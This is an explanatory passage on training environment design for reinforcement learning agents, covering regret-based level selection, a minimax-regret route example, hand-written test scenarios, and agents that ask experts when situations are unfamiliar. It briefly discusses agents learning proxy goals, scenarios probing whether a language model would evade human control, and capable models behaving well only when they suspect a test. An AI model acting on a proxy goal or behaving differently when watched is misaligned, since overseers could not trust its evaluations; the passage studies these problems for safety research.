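XLand's critics have doubted that its approach could extend to real-world tasks at an affordable cost. Developers would have to build far more realistic worlds, and agents tend to exploit any flaw in the simulated physics. Even for self-driving cars, a relatively narrow application, large teams needed years to build simulators good enough for training. XLand's agents also had to learn everything from scratch, and its simple goal language could hardly express what people value.

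Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues add that XLand relied on hand-made rules to select tasks and on population-based training, a compute-intensive method that trains many agents at once to tune the curriculum's settings. MAESTRO avoids both by training a single policy and selecting levels by regret.

Some of the other requirements have become easier to avoid. Stooke and colleagues found that an XLand agent could improve dramatically on a new task with 100 million more training steps (about 30 minutes), while training from scratch often failed completely. DiCode used an existing language model and game, and its agents trained for a hundredth as many steps as XLand's, though in a simpler world. A pretrained language model also has general knowledge and can accept goals in ordinary language.

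Realistic environments still take work to build. DiCode's game engine guarantees consistent physics, but the language model can only rearrange what the engine supports, and each new application needs its own programming interface. Learned world models may be easier to extend but less reliable in their predictions. Even if environments become easier to build, each new task still needs a correct reward.

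### Worst cases that never happen

A regret-maximizing designer gives no weight to how likely a level is. It may train a household robot for a kitchen with forty ovens while the robot still makes mistakes in ordinary kitchens. This would do no harm if the robot could see everything and had unlimited training time, because one policy could be optimal in both kinds of kitchen. But training time is limited, so practice in unlikely kitchens leaves less time for ordinary ones.

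DiCode reserves 20% of its simulation steps for the ordinary game, so the agent always gets some relevant practice. Data-regularized design goes further and keeps generated levels close to real examples, but it may leave out the unusual levels that would reveal that an agent has learned a proxy goal.

A level can help correct an agent's goal even if the agent is unlikely to encounter anything like it after deployment. The mouse may never find cheese on top of a lamp once deployed, but training in a maze with cheese there still penalizes running to the corner. Levels that teach skill should resemble what the agent will face, whereas a level that corrects a goal mainly has to make the true goal and the proxy call for different actions, and what the agent learns there has to carry over to ordinary levels.

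Minimax regret has another peculiarity as a way of setting priorities, which Jiang mentions as an open issue for reinforcement learning. Adding an option can change which of the existing options it selects, even if the new one is not selected itself. Suppose that a delivery robot must pick one route without knowing whether the area is flooded:

| Route | Return if dry | Return if flooded | Largest regret without the tunnel | Largest regret with the tunnel |
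| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Road | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Tunnel | 1.0 | 0 | – | 0.6 |

Minimax regret selects the road when there is no tunnel but switches to the path once the tunnel opens, even though neither the road nor the path has changed. In an open-ended environment, new options appear constantly, so the preferred policy could keep shifting. The effect depends on hidden information, because a robot that could see the flood would take the best route in each case.

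### Broadening the training by hand

Developers can also write unusual scenarios themselves. For a language model, these might place a decision, such as whether to evade human control, in many different contexts. People can choose scenarios for their importance instead of their regret, and can judge the answers without a complete reward function. They may also be able to write scenarios that no simulator could produce as levels.

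The evidence for hand-written scenarios includes a direct test of goals, the CoinRun experiment, in which researchers moved the coin in a few of the training levels. But such scenarios cover only what people think of, and automatic design is meant to overcome that limitation.

Another problem for both approaches is that a capable model may recognize an artificial scenario and behave well only because it suspects a test. Automatic search could make this worse, since the levels with the highest regret are often strange. More varied and realistic contexts should help, but it is hard to check whether they are realistic enough.

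The two approaches can also work together, as they did when the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese. People could list the features that might matter, and a designer could search for the combinations where the agent goes wrong.

Another option is to change how the agent learns its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Starace (2023), which gives agents a description of the task in ordinary language to make them more likely to generalize toward the intended goal. A mouse that understood "go to the cheese" would have a reason to leave the corner even if every training maze had its cheese there. But if the description never changed during training, the mouse might not learn that it matters.

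### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If developers cannot build a level that exposes the proxy, they can still prepare the agent to stop and ask an expert when it encounters an unfamiliar situation, an approach that Trinh and colleagues studied. The expert then provides the guidance that the reward function would have provided in the missing training level.

The penalty for asking determines how cautious the agent should be. If asking loses 0.1 and acting on the wrong goal loses 0.8, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 12.5%. A mouse with a proxy goal may badly underestimate that chance, since running to the corner has always worked. The unfamiliar situation therefore has to prompt the mouse to ask, rather than its own estimate of whether its goal is wrong.

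Recognizing unfamiliar situations is hard for the same reason that searching for levels is. Almost every new maze has a wall arrangement the mouse has never seen. If the mouse asks about every new arrangement, it will ask constantly, but if it learns to ignore them, it may also ignore the cheese's new position. It needs some indication of which differences matter, which varied training levels can provide.

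Asking an expert also works only if the expert knows the right action and has time to give it, which rules out many fast decisions. Where those conditions hold, the answers could improve later training. Each question comes from a real situation that the developers had not covered. If they can rebuild that situation in a simulator, a level designer can produce variations of it.
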